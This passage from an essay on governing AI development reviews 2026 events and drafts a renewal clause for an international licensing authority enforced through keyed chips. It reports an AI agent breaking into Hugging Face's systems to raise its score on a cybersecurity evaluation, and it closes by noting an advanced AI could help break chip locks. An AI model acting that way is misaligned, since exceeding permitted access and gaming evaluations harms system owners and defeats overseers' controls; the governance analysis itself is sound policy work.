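Events in 2026 tested the idea on a small scale. An AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced his company to pause its training. He later said developers might have to pace their work. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that senior figures from rival companies,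 including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary.

In September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies announced a voluntary accord rather than binding limits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A few days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down appeals for cooperation with China. The incident had changed what some executives said, but not American policy. Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly reply that the incident was too small to count as a crisis.

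Their argument better explains how an authority might begin than how members would reform it later. They accept that past crises have not reliably produced good rules, and governments that act in a panic may give a new body too much power. If a crisis did produce an authority, Gersen's case for temporary laws after frightening events would apply, and an early end date would be especially valuable.

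### A worked clause

Suppose that 60 governments create an authority to license large training runs and inspect data centres. A renewal clause for it could combine the safer parts of these proposals:

1. The authority's powers last for five years. A majority of members may set an earlier end date if they give 12 months' notice.
2. If members do not renew the powers in time, the existing limits on training stay in force and inspections continue. The authority may not impose new limits, approve larger training runs or train AI systems itself. Its director and board leave office.
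3. Renewal needs 36 votes, three-fifths of all members. No member has a veto, and the authority may not suspend a member's right to vote. Members may consider making the authority permanent only in the last year of a term.
4. A separate review office, which members fund in advance, has full access to the authority's records and AI systems. It publishes a draft renewal a year before the end date, and members must vote on it. They may amend the draft, but the authority may only comment.
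5. Chips in large data centres need a regular licence to keep working. Seven governments hold the keys, and five must agree to issue a licence. Licences for large training runs end with the authority's term unless members renew it. Licences for inspection and for ordinary use of existing AI systems continue.

If 30 members voted to renew, 20 voted against and ten stayed away, the renewal would fail by six votes. The director and board would lose their jobs, but inspectors would keep working in data centres, so there would be no sudden gap of the kind Madison feared. Governments that wanted larger training runs would need a renewal to get them approved, and those that wanted stricter limits would need one because better algorithms would gradually make the old limits too loose. Both groups would therefore have a reason to return to the talks.

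Even if the United States and China both held keys and wanted to ignore the result, they would need three other keyholders to license the chips. But any three keyholders could stop every large training run by refusing to cooperate. The founders would have to accept that risk to prevent a few powerful members from overriding the vote.

Enforcing the clause depends on chips that can tell training from ordinary use and that their owners cannot unlock, a weakness that better drafting cannot remove. Governments would first need to develop and test such chips. Even then, the keys would matter only while the authority and its strongest members needed licensed chips. An advanced AI system might help the authority or one of those members break the locks, make chips without locks or train powerful models on ordinary computers. If that happened in the third year of a term, the keyholders could no longer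 enforce the clause by withholding keys in the fifth.
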